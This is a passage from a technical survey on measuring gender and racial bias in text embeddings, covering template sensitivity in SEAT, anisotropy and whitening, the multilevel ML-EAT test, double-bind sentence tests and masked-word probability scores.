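Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) compared eleven templates on BERT in *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*. They used 30 occupations stereotyped as female, such as "nurse" and "librarian", and 30 stereotyped as male, such as "carpenter" and "pilot". They tested how these were associated with eight female words, such as "woman" and "aunt", and eight male words, such as "man" and "uncle". They drew 20 random subsets, each with ten occupations from each list, and calculated a SEAT score for every subset in each template.

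By chance, some subsets contain more strongly stereotyped occupations than others. If two templates are neutral, the subsets that score high in one should also score high in the other, so the two sets of 20 scores should correlate closely.

Nine of the eleven templates were supposedly bleached. Eight of these resemble the original SEAT templates, such as "This is the ___." and "The ___ is here.", and the ninth, "The ___ is a ...", has a second gap for the model to fill. The remaining two, "The ___ is an engineer." and "The ___ is a nurse with superior technical skills.", are deliberately unbleached.

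In the version published a year later, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2022) give the correlation for each of the 55 pairs of templates, once with the CLS vector and once with the tested word's own vector. The table summarises these correlations. With 20 subsets, a correlation must exceed about 0.44 to be significant at the 0.05 level.

| | CLS vector | Tested word's vector |
|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation | 0.23 | 0.50 |
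| Highest | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| Lowest | −0.57 | −0.18 |
| Significant positive correlations | 17 | 34 |
| Negative correlations | 14 | 5 |

With the CLS vector, scores are inconsistent even between bleached templates. "There is the ___." and "The ___ is there." contain the same words, but their scores are almost uncorrelated (−0.07). The scores for "The ___ is a person." and "It is the ___." have a correlation of −0.48, so subsets that look more stereotyped with one template tend to look less so with the other.

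The tested word's vector gives much steadier results, which is a good argument for using it, though the template still influences it somewhat through attention.

Delobelle and colleagues also compared six ways of making the vector. Four use the tested word's pieces: the first piece in a template, the average of the pieces in a template, the average with no template, and an average over BERT's first four layers with no template. Scores from these four correlate with each other at 0.69 to 0.90. The correlation is highest between the first piece and the average in a template, which fits the earlier finding that the choice of piece matters little in BERT. Scores from the CLS vector of a template correlate with those four at only 0.45 to 0.59. Scores from the sixth method, the CLS vector of an isolated word, correlate significantly with only one of the other five.

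These correlations compare how templates rank the subsets, not how much bias they show overall. Two templates could both give an average d of 1 and still correlate weakly. The experiment also covers only one model and one kind of bias. Steadier scores are not necessarily more accurate, because a word vector that kept its usual stereotype regardless of the sentence's meaning would also score similarly across templates. Klein and colleagues found something close to this in Dutch occupation words.

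### Measuring how empty a template is

Delobelle and colleagues also tested the templates without calculating any bias scores. BERT's training taught it to predict missing words, so it can assign a probability to every word that might fill the blank. If two templates are equally empty, the probabilities should be the same in both. To measure the difference, the study used relative entropy, also called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, with "This is the ___." (T₁) as the reference:

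D(Tᵢ, T₁) = sum over words x of P(x | Tᵢ) × ln( P(x | Tᵢ) / P(x | T₁) )

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Over the whole vocabulary, "That is the ___." has a divergence of 0.70, which means that the words likely to fill its blank are, on a geometric average, about twice as probable there as in the reference template. "The ___ is an engineer." has a divergence of 4.70, which corresponds to a ratio of about 110.

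| Template | Whole vocabulary | Gendered words only |
|---|---|---|
| That is the ___. | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| There is the ___. | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| Here is the ___. | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| The ___ is here. | 1.04 | 0.22 |
| The ___ is there. | 1.15 | 0.14 |
| The ___ is a person. | 2.35 | 0.17 |
| It is the ___. | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| The ___ is a ... (second gap) | 2.57 | 0.83 |
| The ___ is an engineer. | 4.70 | 1.49 |
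| The ___ is a nurse with superior technical skills. | 5.02 | 0.72 |

The first column separates the bleached templates from the unbleached ones, but much of what it measures is harmless. For example, "The ___ is a person." naturally favours words for people. The second column covers only words such as "woman" and "uncle", so it is more relevant to gender bias. The seven simple templates have low values there. Testers also treat the template with a second gap as neutral, but it scores 0.83, higher than the unbleached sentence about a nurse, which is designed to have an effect.

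A template with a low divergence can still give different bias scores from other templates. "There is the ___." has a gendered divergence of only 0.06, but with the CLS vector, its scores' correlations with those of the eight templates below it in the table run from −0.25 to 0.39, and none is significant. The divergence concerns which words BERT expects in the blank, while the score depends on where the resulting vectors lie, and a template can change one without much changing the other.

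Sentence-level scores can be stable across templates when the test compares two versions of a model. Jeliński and colleagues compared Llama before and after fine-tuning, using six templates that differed in subject, voice and wording. The anchor-based score, computed from averaged token vectors, had a mean ROC AUC of 0.902 with a standard deviation of 0.008 across templates. ROC AUC is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen case of increased bias as more biased than a randomly chosen case without it, so 0.5 is chance. Rewording the positive and negative attribute sentences had a larger effect, giving a mean of 0.863 and a standard deviation of 0.030. The stability across templates is probably due partly to subtracting one version's score from the other's, which cancels anything the shared template adds equally to both.

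### How crowded vectors distort an association

Anisotropy, the crowding of vectors into a narrow range of directions, does not by itself hide a bias, because it brings every cosine close to 1 without changing d.

Suppose that every vector is the sum of a large component c, which all words share, and a smaller part u of the word's own. Let the own parts all have the same length and stand at right angles to c. The cosine between two words with own parts u and v is then

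cos = (|c|² + u · v) / (|c|² + |u|²)

The association score subtracts one mean cosine from another, which cancels the shared component's term, |c|², in the numerator. This leaves the association between the words' own parts, u, multiplied by |u|² / (|c|² + |u|²). If the own parts of unrelated words are at right angles on average, that factor equals 1 minus the mean cosine between unrelated words. At a mean cosine of 0.997, every association is more than 300 times smaller than it would be without the shared component. The effect size does not depend on scale, so it stays the same.

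The distortion appears when words also differ along a dominant direction, one in which the vectors vary much more than in others. Suppose that the career words lie slightly further along this direction than the family words do. Each name's score then gains an extra term:

s(w, A, B) ≈ association from meaning + δ × r(w)

Here r(w) is the name's position along the dominant direction, and δ depends on how far apart the two attribute lists are along it. This direction may be unrelated to careers and could, for example, reflect word frequency. Because r(w) varies so much, even a small δ can outweigh the association from meaning.

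The effect depends on how r(w) relates to the groups. The four names used earlier have associations of 0.10 (John), 0.06 (Paul), −0.02 (Amy) and 0.02 (Katie), which give a d of 1.79.

- If the extra term is unrelated to gender, it acts like the varying contexts in natural sentences, and d shrinks.
- If it adds 0.12 to both men's names, d rises to 1.96. Even if no name had any association with careers, the same 0.12 would give a d of 2.
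- If it subtracts 0.12 from both men's names, d becomes −1.41, and a strong stereotype appears as its opposite.

### Whitening the vectors

Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, tried to remove this distortion before calculating WEAT scores. They ran all ten WEAT tests on two sets of static vectors (GloVe and word2vec) and five other models: BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2, and the SimCSE versions of BERT and RoBERTa, which add contrastive training.

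For the three language models and the two contrastive ones, they looked for up to 20 sentences containing each test word in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They took the word's vector from the top layer, averaging the vectors of its pieces if the tokenizer had split it, and then averaged over the sentences. This gave each word a single vector and each test a single effect size d, as in the original WEAT.

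Whitening is a transformation that evens out variance across directions. Ono and colleagues estimated the mean vector μ and the covariance matrix Σ for each model from up to 100,000 samples, using sentences for the contextual models and vocabulary items for the static ones. The covariance matrix records how much the vectors vary in each direction. They then replaced each test word's vector x with

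z = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

Subtracting μ removes the component that all the vectors share. Multiplying by Σ^(−1/2) divides each vector's component along each principal direction by the standard deviation in that direction, which compresses high-variance directions and stretches low-variance ones. Several transformations have this effect, and Ono and colleagues chose ZCA whitening, which moves the vectors least on average. They also added 0.001 to each variance so that directions with almost no variance would not be stretched too far.

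The table gives the mean cosine between 2,000 randomly chosen vectors before whitening. The two middle columns give the rank correlation between cosines and human similarity ratings before and after whitening. The last column counts the WEAT results that lost or gained significance at the 0.05 level.

| Model | Mean cosine | Word similarity (WordSim-353) | Sentence similarity (STS-B) | Results lost / gained |
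|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.997 | 0.263 → 0.620 | 0.428 → 0.596 | 2 / 3 |
| RoBERTa | 0.954 | 0.446 → 0.559 | 0.650 → 0.648 | 0 / 1 |
| BERT | 0.821 | 0.560 → 0.658 | 0.633 → 0.578 | 3 / 2 |
| RoBERTa, contrastive | 0.475 | 0.536 → 0.532 | 0.845 → 0.811 | 2 / 1 |
| BERT, contrastive | 0.386 | 0.718 → 0.734 | 0.840 → 0.786 | 1 / 3 |
| GloVe | 0.192 | 0.477 → 0.586 | 0.560 → 0.599 | 1 / 0 |
| word2vec | 0.059 | 0.686 → 0.661 | 0.707 → 0.684 | 3 / 0 |

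After whitening, the mean cosine was 0.04 or lower in every model. Whitening almost guarantees this, so it doesn't show that the new scores are better. The similarity ratings are an independent check, and agreement with them improved substantially for individual words in GPT-2, RoBERTa and BERT.

Of the 70 WEAT results, 12 lost significance, 10 gained it, and another seven stayed significant but moved by more than 0.5. The total number of significant results fell only from 44 to 42, so an average over all the tests would have hidden most of the effect.

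A higher mean cosine did not always come with more changes. RoBERTa had a mean cosine of 0.954 and one change, while word2vec had a mean cosine of 0.059 and three changes. This fits the derivation above, in which a shared component does not change d and only uneven distortion does.

### Whether the whitened scores are better

The control tests offer the clearest evidence that they are. GPT-2 initially scored −0.87 on musical instruments and weapons, meaning it placed weapons closer than instruments to pleasant words. After whitening, it scored 1.05 on that test, and its score for flowers and insects rose from 0.25 to 1.13. Across the seven models, significant results on these two tests rose from 10 of 14 to 13 of 14.

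The GPT-2 result also helps explain an anomaly in Tan and Celis's earlier study, where the smaller GPT-2's sentence vectors showed a preference for instruments over weapons but its word vectors showed the reverse. The model had apparently learned the usual preference, but the geometry of its word vectors may have hidden it.

Whitening can also damage a valid result. The contrastive RoBERTa model scored 1.47 on instruments and weapons, but whitening reduced this to a non-significant 0.15. Whitening gives all directions the same weight, even though some high-variance directions may carry real meaning and some low-variance ones may contain mostly noise.

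The race tests, which account for 8 of the 12 results that lost significance, are harder to judge. After whitening, BERT's scores on the three tests fell from 0.55, 1.19 and 1.18 to −0.30, 0.31 and 0.41, and none of the new scores is significant. GPT-2 kept only one of its three significant results. The original scores may have reflected a difference in frequency between European American and African American names, whose effect whitening then reduced. But whitening may also have removed part of a real association. Ono and colleagues do not settle on a cause, and they warn against treating the loss of significance as evidence of less bias.

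The maths and science tests bear on May and colleagues' suspicion about cosine similarity. In 2019 they found that BERT linked maths, but not science, with men. BERT's word vectors had the same pattern in the new study, scoring 1.54 on maths and a non-significant 0.48 on science. Whitening changed the scores to 1.51 and 1.15, both significant, so the shape of the vector space may have caused the contradiction in BERT. In five of the other six models, though, whitening moved the two scores slightly further apart.

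Ono and colleagues estimated the transformation from one collection of text and did not test how much the results depend on that choice or on the added 0.001. They recommend reporting the original and whitened scores together.

### What this implies for sentence vectors

Ono and colleagues calculated bias scores only from word-level vectors. They suggest using whitening with SEAT as well, but its effect on sentence-level bias scores can only be inferred. In the sentence-similarity results, whitening improved agreement with human ratings for GPT-2 and GloVe but lowered it for BERT, word2vec and both contrastive models. Whitening could therefore also make BERT's sentence vectors less useful for detecting bias.

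There is some evidence that geometry also affects sentence-level scores. In Jeliński and colleagues' experiment with Llama, the SEAT-style baseline, which is designed to find stereotypes, had an ROC AUC of 0.778. CKA drift, which measures how far the sentence vectors moved during fine-tuning but not whether they moved towards positive or negative words, did better on the same benchmark, with an ROC AUC of 0.864. Rotating the fine-tuned model's vectors to line up with the original's produced scores no better than chance. A rotation keeps all the angles within a space, so it cannot undo a change in the shape of that space.

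### What a single effect size conceals

A tester can look for some of these problems by breaking d into its parts. Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe (2024), in *ML-EAT*, propose a multilevel test that reports three sets of figures. Level 1 is the usual d. Level 2 gives each target list its own effect size, which compares its closeness to the A words with its closeness to the B words:

d(T) = (mean of u(T, a) over A − mean of u(T, b) over B) / standard deviation of u(T, x) over all words in A and B

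Here u(T, a) is the average cosine between attribute word a and all the words in target list T. The permutation test at this level shuffles the attribute words instead of the target words. Level 3 gives the mean and standard deviation of the cosines for each of the four pairings of a target list with an attribute list.

The table shows four tests on the GloVe vectors used in the original WEAT. All four have a large, significant d. An asterisk marks a significant score at Level 2.

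| Test (X and Y, A and B) | d | X alone | Y alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruments and weapons, pleasant and unpleasant | 1.53 | 1.15* | −0.59* |
| Young and old people's names, pleasant and unpleasant | 1.21 | 1.09* | 0.94* |
| Men's and women's names, career and family | 1.81 | 0.31 | −1.39* |
| European American and African American names, pleasant and unpleasant | 1.40 | 0.46 | −0.31 |

Only the first row has the pattern people usually assume, in which each group is close to its own attribute. Names typical of older people are also associated with pleasant words, but less strongly than names typical of younger people. In the career test, women's names lean strongly towards family, but men's names have no significant lean towards career. In the race test, neither group has a significant association on its own. African American names have average cosines of about zero with both pleasant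 and unpleasant words, which Wolfe and colleagues attribute to how rarely these names appear in the training text.

Level 2 can also show how a change of template reverses d. Wolfe and colleagues tested CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space, on pictures of white and Black people. With the pleasant and unpleasant words alone, d was 1.05, meaning that the pictures of white people were relatively closer to the pleasant words. When the researchers put each word into the phrase "a picture that brings to mind ...", d became −1.20. Both results are significant. At Level 2, both groups leaned towards the unpleasant words with and without the phrase. The white group's score went from −1.27 to −0.94 and the Black group's from −1.40 to −0.87, so modest changes in the two scores reversed their order.

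Anisotropy is visible at Level 3. In the smallest GPT-2 model, with words in the template "This is ___.", the mean cosines for all ten tests lie between 0.97 and 0.99. The effect sizes on the two control tests, flowers versus insects (0.42) and instruments versus weapons (−0.20), are not significant. In GPT-2 XL, the largest version, the mean cosines lie between 0.18 and 0.49, and the effect sizes on the control tests are 1.65 and 0.95. Eight of its ten results are significant and in the expected direction, while none of the smaller model's are. The larger model may be far more biased, but the effect sizes alone don't establish this, because the smaller model's failure on the control tests suggests that its scores could not have revealed much bias even if it were present.

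Level 2 has its own weakness in a crowded space. Calculating d subtracts one group's association from the other's, which cancels anything the two groups share, but Level 2 does not subtract. In the smallest GPT-2, men's and women's names both lean strongly towards career, with scores of 1.31 and 1.30. In GPT-2 XL, both lean towards family, at −0.81 and −1.02. The nearly identical scores in the smallest GPT-2 probably depend more on where the career and family words lie in its space than on the names. That model's d of 0.08 correctly shows that the two groups of names hardly differ.

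## Bias that depends on the meaning of a whole sentence

Some social biases depend on a combination of facts rather than any one word. In experiments by the psychologist Madeline Heilman and her colleagues in 2004, people judged women who had clearly succeeded in a male-dominated job to be less likable and more hostile than equally successful men. When the success was uncertain, they judged the women to be less competent than the men. May and colleagues call this a double bind, because women are judged more harshly either way. The dislike in the first case comes from a whole statement, such as "Amy is a superior engineer", rather than from "Amy", "superior" or "engineer" alone.

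Such a bias shows up as a change in the gap between men and women from one context to another. With likable words as list A and unlikable words as list B, the gap in a context c is

gap(c) = mean of s over the men's sentences − mean of s over the women's sentences

and the sentence-level bias is

gap(successful engineer) − gap(neutral)

Suppose men and women both average 0.05 towards the likable words in neutral sentences. In sentences about successful engineers, the men average 0.06 and the women 0.01, so the gap grows from 0 to 0.05. If the women's names alone caused the gap, it would be about the same in both contexts.

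An average of static word vectors can't represent a bias like this. Averaging adds the word vectors together, so replacing "John" with "Amy" changes the score by the same amount whatever the other words are, apart from differences in vector length. To represent such a bias, a model has to combine the words in some other way.

A single WEAT score can't reveal bias that depends on the meaning of a whole sentence, because it covers only one context. Comparing scores from two contexts helps, but the effect size d is the difference in mean association between the two target groups divided by a standard deviation that is computed separately for each context. So d can rise from one context to the other while the difference stays the same.

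### What the test requires

WEAT and its descendants need four lists that each represent one coherent concept, and a contrast that the tester has chosen in advance, such as likable against unlikable. They also need vector similarity to reflect the relation being tested. Names and adjectives often meet these conditions, but many statements, such as negated ones, do not.

"Amy is a competent engineer" and "Amy is not a competent engineer" share a topic and nearly all their words, but they make opposite claims. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) gives three example sentences, the first of which should be much closer to the second than to the third. Most general-purpose embedding models failed to put the pairs in that order. A sentence that rejects a stereotype, such as "It is a myth that women are bad engineers," may therefore have an embedding close to that of the stereotype.

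The vector may still encode the negation. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examines text encoders trained to match captions with images, and measures how a text's vector changes when "not" comes before a concept. The change is 0.31 times as long as the whole vector. If the negated and plain vectors have equal length, their cosine is about 0.95, so they look almost identical. But the changes for different concepts point in similar directions, with a mean cosine of 0.62. The change also carries the right information, since it ranks images without the concept above images with it 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

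A consistent change of this kind cancels out in WEAT. Suppose that "not" adds the same vector n to every sentence about John, Paul, Amy and Katie. Each association score then shifts by roughly n · g, where g is the direction from one attribute list to the other. The effect size d subtracts the women's mean score from the men's, so it hardly changes. The test would give nearly the same d for "John is competent." and "Amy is competent." as for their negations, even though the negated sentences mean the opposite.

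An implied insult also fails to meet the other two requirements. "For a woman, Amy writes good code" contains no hostile word. It is insulting because it assumes that women usually write bad code, and the reader has to supply that assumption. A tester could collect similar remarks, but one might be about parking and another about mathematics. Since they would have little in common except what they imply, they would not form a coherent list in a vector space arranged largely by topic. The tester would also have to know each assumption beforehand to choose attribute words for it.

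In *Position*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested how well current embedding models capture implied meaning. One of their examples is "Bart managed to pass the test", which suggests that nobody expected Bart to pass. They compared 14 embedding models with a bag of tokens, a baseline that records which tokens a text contains but not their order. The table gives accuracy on three of their seven datasets.

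| Dataset | Random guessing | Bag of tokens | Best embedding model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit hate speech | 27.5% | 59.6% | 67.1% |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 59.2% | 80.7% | 85.4% |
| Implicature (what a remark suggests) | 48.5% | 56.5% | 80.3% |

On the two social datasets, vocabulary alone accounts for most of the improvement over guessing, and the best model adds only 7.5 and 4.7 points. One model, Angle, does slightly worse than the bag of tokens on implicit hate speech. The result on implicature is much better, so some current embeddings contain implied meaning. Sun and colleagues suspect the models do best where the implication goes along with particular words or phrasings.

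These figures probably overstate what WEAT could find in the same vectors. A classifier trained on labelled examples can learn which directions in the space matter for hate speech. WEAT is untrained and measures only along the direction its attribute lists define.

### The double-bind tests

May and colleagues turned Heilman's experiments into two tests, each with eight men's names and eight women's names. In the test where success is clear, the unbleached target sentences have the form "Amy is an engineer with superior technical skills." The attribute sentences begin with "The engineer is" and end with one of eight likable words, such as "honest", or one of eight unlikable ones, such as "pushy". In the test where success is uncertain, the target sentences have the form "Amy is an engineer", and the attributes are ten words for competence and ten for incompetence.

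The competence lists include words for other traits. "Strong" and "tough" are in the first list and "gentle" is in the second, so an encoder that links men with toughness and women with gentleness will score high even if it does not link gender with ability.

As controls, May and colleagues ran both tests on isolated words and bleached templates. The scores are listed in the order isolated, bleached, unbleached. A positive score means men are closer to the favourable words. One asterisk marks a result significant at 0.01, and two mark a result that stays significant after the Holm-Bonferroni correction.

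| Encoder | Competence | Likability |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe average | 1.62* / 0.79** / 0.84 | 1.29* / 0.69* / 0.51 |
| InferSent | 1.09 / 0.57* / 1.42* | 0.65 / 0.37 / 1.33* |
| GenSen | 1.49* / 0.83** / 1.03 | 1.31* / 0.25 / 0.05 |
| Universal Sentence Encoder | 1.51* / 0.25 / 0.71 | 0.16 / 0.32 / 0.48 |
| ELMo (faulty code) | −0.35 / −0.15 / 0.20 | −0.60 / −0.45 / −0.90 |
| GPT | −0.28 / 0.10 / 0.71 | 0.91 / −0.20 / −0.87 |
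| BERT (large) | −0.81 / 0.39 / 1.17* | −0.55 / −0.35 / 0.99 |

BERT comes closest to the expected pattern. Its competence score favours women with names alone, slightly favours men in bleached sentences, and reaches 1.17 in unbleached sentences, which say that the person is an engineer. Its likability score rises from −0.35 in bleached sentences to 0.99 in unbleached ones.

The evidence is weaker than the size of these changes suggests. With only 16 names, d has to exceed about 1.16 to be significant at 0.01, so BERT's 1.17 is barely significant before the correction and not significant after it. The bleached version has 128 target sentences and needs a d of only about 0.41, which is why GloVe's 0.79 remains significant after the correction and BERT's larger score does not. The only double-bind results that remain significant are the two bleached competence scores for GloVe and GenSen. As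 May and colleagues point out, these show an association between women and incompetence that does not depend on context, which is a word-level bias.

The bleached and unbleached versions also differ in more than meaning. The unbleached version has one template instead of eight, so differences between templates no longer add to the standard deviation in d. Scores can therefore move away from zero even if the model ignores the job. In 12 of the 14 comparisons in the table, the unbleached score is indeed further from zero than the bleached one. For ELMo and GPT, the likability score moves in the opposite direction from the one the double bind predicts.

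GloVe's results are another reason for caution in attributing BERT's rise from 0.39 to 1.17 to sentence-level bias. GloVe's competence score changes by the same amount, 0.78, falling from 1.62 for isolated words to 0.84 for "Amy is an engineer." Differences in vector length must have caused this drop, because an average of static vectors cannot represent what being an engineer implies about Amy.

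May and colleagues wrote longer versions that control for context better. Each target is a short passage about an assistant vice president at an aircraft company, with much of the wording taken from Heilman's materials. The fullest passage on clear success describes a "stellar performer" in the top 5% of employees. The shortest keeps only the first sentence, which gives the job but not the performance, so the two passages describe the same job and differ only in whether they describe success. But the passages indicate the person's gender several times, through pronouns as well as the name, so a general gender association could have a stronger effect in the longer ones.

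### The same sentences in a second study

Tan and Celis reran the double-bind tests and added the word-level encoding of the name. Their GloVe scores match the earlier ones exactly, which suggests that the sentences were the same, but their BERT scores differ. For the same large version of BERT, the unbleached competence score is 0.60 instead of 1.17, and the likability score reverses from 0.99 to −0.97. The one encoder that had seemed to show the double bind therefore did not show it again, probably because of differences in the software or the model files.

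The smaller BERT model fits the prediction better. At the sentence level, its likability score rises from −0.66 in bleached sentences to 0.74 in unbleached ones, and at the word level it rises from 0.64 to 1.29. In the large model, both scores fall.

For the small GPT-2, the unbleached competence test gives a significant 1.26 at the sentence level and −0.72 at the word level. A test of word vectors alone would have missed the association. For the larger GPT-2, the signs are reversed, with −0.59 for sentences and 0.56 for words.

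GPT-2's word-level score cannot capture the double bind. Because GPT-2 ignores later tokens, the vector at "Amy" is the same in "Amy is an engineer." as in "Amy is here." and contains nothing about engineering. The score can still change between the bleached and unbleached versions, but only because the attribute sentences differ and the test no longer includes templates that put the name later. This change can be large. The original GPT's word-level likability score goes from −0.03 to −1.22, although its name vectors contain no information about the job or the superior skills.

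Encoding the whole statement is not enough to make the sentence-level score of 1.26 evidence of a double bind. The small GPT-2 already scores 1.00 on competence when given the names alone, so much of the association may come from the names.

Tan and Celis found a similar pattern for race, using the same attributes and sentences with European American and African American names. For the smaller BERT, the sentence-level competence score is 1.19 in bleached templates and 1.23 in sentences about engineers. The likability scores are 1.14 and 1.30 respectively. The large model's scores are also almost the same in both conditions. A tester would expect this if the scores mostly reflected the names rather than the rest of the sentence.

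### The doubt raised by Husse and Spitz

Husse and Spitz compared word and sentence vectors on five models. They questioned whether any of the methods they tested could detect the complex sentence-level biases of natural language, because sentence-level encodings had produced weaker scores and the word lists came from a test designed for words.

Their experiments can't establish this, because none of their eight tests looks for a sentence-level bias. Each test looks for an association between lists of words or phrases, whether the sentences are templates or Reddit comments, and none is a double-bind test. A low score on these tests means that a name's association has become hard to detect in the sentence vector. It doesn't show whether an association that came from the sentence itself would also be hard to detect.

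The rest of a Reddit comment is noise that lowers d when a tester wants to measure bias associated with the name "Katie", but it is part of what the tester wants to measure when the bias depends on what the comment says about Katie. The loss that Husse and Spitz found in Reddit comments therefore may not occur in tests of bias that depends on the meaning of a whole sentence.

Testing their doubt directly would require sentences with known bias and balanced vocabulary. For example, "The manager trusted the man but not the woman" and "The manager trusted the woman but not the man" contain the same words, so only a model that represents who was trusted can tell them apart. If a WEAT-type test could not separate two lists of such sentences, that would be good evidence for the doubt. At present, the failures with negation and the inconsistent double-bind scores support it better than the word-list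 experiments do.

### How much context reaches a word's vector

A contextual word vector might avoid the problem. If the vector for "engineer" in "Amy is an engineer" represented a female engineer, a word-level test could measure the model's associations with her.

In the Dutch BERT model that Klein and colleagues trained, the vectors for occupations often kept their stereotypical gender whatever the sentence said. The tests used 5,148 short sentences and a boundary between male and female words, which correctly classified over 92% of explicitly gendered words, such as the Dutch for "king" and "aunt". The occupation's vector fell on the side matching the subject's gender in 82.5% of stereotypical sentences and 43.7% of counter-stereotypical ones.

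A breakdown by grammatical form suggests that the subject had almost no influence. Many Dutch occupations have a basic form that can refer to anyone and a separate form with a feminine ending. The table shows the share of basic-form vectors on the male side, calculated from the published accuracies.

| Occupation, basic form | Male subject | Female subject |
|---|---|---|
| Held mostly by men | 93% | 91% |
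| Held mostly by women | 40% | 40% |

Changing "the man is a plumber" to "the woman is a plumber" moved only about 2% of vectors across the boundary, assuming the same occupations appeared with both subjects. A feminine ending on the occupation had a far stronger effect. When the subject was female and the occupation was held mostly by men, 83% of the feminine forms fell on the female side, compared with 9% of the basic forms.

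These percentages count only the vectors that cross the boundary. The subject could have moved many vectors towards the female side without moving them across it. A WEAT-type test might detect this because it uses the size of each association, not just its sign. The boundary may also be a poor guide to the gender of the person described. Klein and colleagues fitted it to words that are gendered in themselves, so it may reflect word form, while the model represents the plumber's gender along some other direction. They acknowledge that their method mixes grammatical endings with social stereotypes.

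The model is also small by current standards. Klein and colleagues trained it on about 26 million words from 508 books, under 1% of the original BERT's training data. Their result is a reason not to assume that a contextual vector captures the full meaning of its sentence, but a larger model may make better use of the subject.

### Whole job postings in current embedding models

*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* seems to offer the best evidence that a WEAT-type test can work on whole texts. Its targets are 20 agentic and 20 communal job postings, and its attributes are eight male and eight female words, such as "he", "son", "she" and "daughter". With Gemma-embedding, the effect size d is 1.42 for the job titles and 1.01 for the full descriptions. With Qwen3-embedding, it is 1.45 for the titles and in the same range for the descriptions. All four results are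 significant.

The postings differ in vocabulary by design. The researchers asked a language model to write each one around keywords for its theme. They then checked it against published lists of agentic and communal words and made sure it contained no words from the opposite theme. One agentic posting includes the phrase "ambitious, decisive professional who thrives in a competitive environment", while a communal one mentions "compassionate communication" and "warm relationships with families". An encoder could tell the two kinds of posting apart by their adjectives alone, without representing the meaning of any sentence.

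The job titles make this explanation more likely. Titles such as "Construction Project Manager" and "Early Childhood Assistant" contain no statement, yet they score at least as high as the descriptions, a result that ordinary stereotypes about occupations could produce. The two sets of descriptions also cover different kinds of job, so their scores may partly reflect occupation too.

The same study found a bias that does depend on the combination of a candidate's gender and a job posting's wording, but in chat models instead of embeddings. Six models acted as recruiters and rated from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend each job to a candidate. For women, the average was 7.53 for communal postings and 6.72 for agentic ones. For men, it was 7.11 and 6.85. Agentic wording thus lowered the average rating for women by about half a point more than for men. The WEAT scores don't allow this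 comparison because the texts in that test do not include a candidate.

The two methods also differ on which part of the posting matters. The difference for women remained when the chat models were given only the descriptions, but was no longer significant when they were given only the titles. Yet titles had produced the highest WEAT scores. This means that a large d for a text is a poor guide to how a model will use that text, though the results aren't contradictory, because the chat and embedding models are different.

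Two simple controls would help separate meaning from vocabulary. The researchers could shuffle the words within each posting, or calculate the same scores from a bag of tokens. They could also add postings that reject the agentic traits, such as "We do not want dominant or competitive people." If such a posting still scored as agentic, the score would reflect its vocabulary rather than what the employer wants.

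### Other audits of text embeddings

*Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* uses 99,000 real biographies of people in 28 professions instead of templates. For each profession, it reports the average cosine similarity between men's and women's biographies and treats a higher value as less bias. The basic version of E5, a multilingual embedding model, scores 0.776. After fine-tuning by knowledge distillation, which trains a model to imitate another model's outputs, it scores 0.599. The score fell in all 28 professions (p < 0.00000001).

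Despite that p-value, the difference may have little to do with gender. The score does not compare the cosine between a man's and a woman's biography with the cosine between two women's biographies, so it would fall if distillation made all biographies less similar, even if men's and women's were no easier to tell apart. When the researcher subtracted the mean vector or removed the directions of greatest variation, the difference became unstable and sometimes changed sign. The audit therefore does not treat the biography result as conclusive on its own.

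Whole-text comparisons can easily exaggerate statistical significance when they treat every pair of texts as an independent observation. An earlier analysis, which the audit corrects, did this with biographies, counting up to 290 million pairs in one profession. As a result, a difference of 0.0046 in mean cosine had a p-value of practically zero. The corrected analysis uses one score per profession.

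The audit's other measure takes incomplete sentences from StereoSet, a collection of stereotypes, and compares each one with a stereotypical and a counter-stereotypical completion. A positive score means the stereotypical completion is closer. Distillation raises E5's score for professions from 0.002 to 0.013 but lowers its score for race from 0.009 to about zero. The audit emphasises the result for professions, while the result for race would suggest that distillation reduced bias. It ran 24 such tests without correcting for multiple comparisons. The sentences also test meaning less than they may seem to, because the completions can differ by a single word, and that word's own associations may decide which is closer.

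Researchers also use sentence vectors to look for bias in texts that other models have written. *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi* (2026) splits each generated story into sentences and calculates

bias(sentence) = cos(sentence, male centroid) − cos(sentence, female centroid)

Each centroid is an average vector representing male or female stereotypical language. A story gets the score of its most extreme sentence in either direction. If one sentence scores 0.10 and another −0.11, the story counts as female-leaning. A longer story is also more likely to contain an extreme sentence.

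This method relies on the encoder to recognise stereotypes, so any bias or blind spot in the encoder affects the measurement. For example, the sentence "She was never timid or weak" contradicts a stereotype about women, but it contains a female pronoun and two words often applied to women. If the encoder handles negation as poorly as many current models do, the sentence could score as stereotypically female and decide the result for the whole story.

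## Checks that do not rely on similarity between vectors

More cosine tests cannot settle whether a sentence vector with a low bias score hides a bias, because they may share the same weakness. Researchers have therefore examined the words a model predicts, classifiers trained on its vectors, and its behaviour in tasks.

### Predicting a missing word

A tester can also look for a stereotype in the words BERT predicts for a blank, without comparing any vectors. Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, did this with the log probability bias score. Take the sentence "___ is a programmer." BERT gives "he" and "she" each a probability of filling the blank. "He" may be likelier simply because it starts more sentences, so the tester also blanks out the job and reads the probabilities in "___ is a ___." The association of a pronoun with the job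 is

log( P(pronoun | "___ is a programmer") / P(pronoun | "___ is a ___") )

and the bias score is the association for "he" minus the association for "she". Suppose the probabilities are 0.6 for "he" and 0.1 for "she" with the job visible, and 0.4 and 0.2 with it blank. The score is log(0.6/0.4) − log(0.1/0.2), or about 1.10. Without the correction it would be 1.79.

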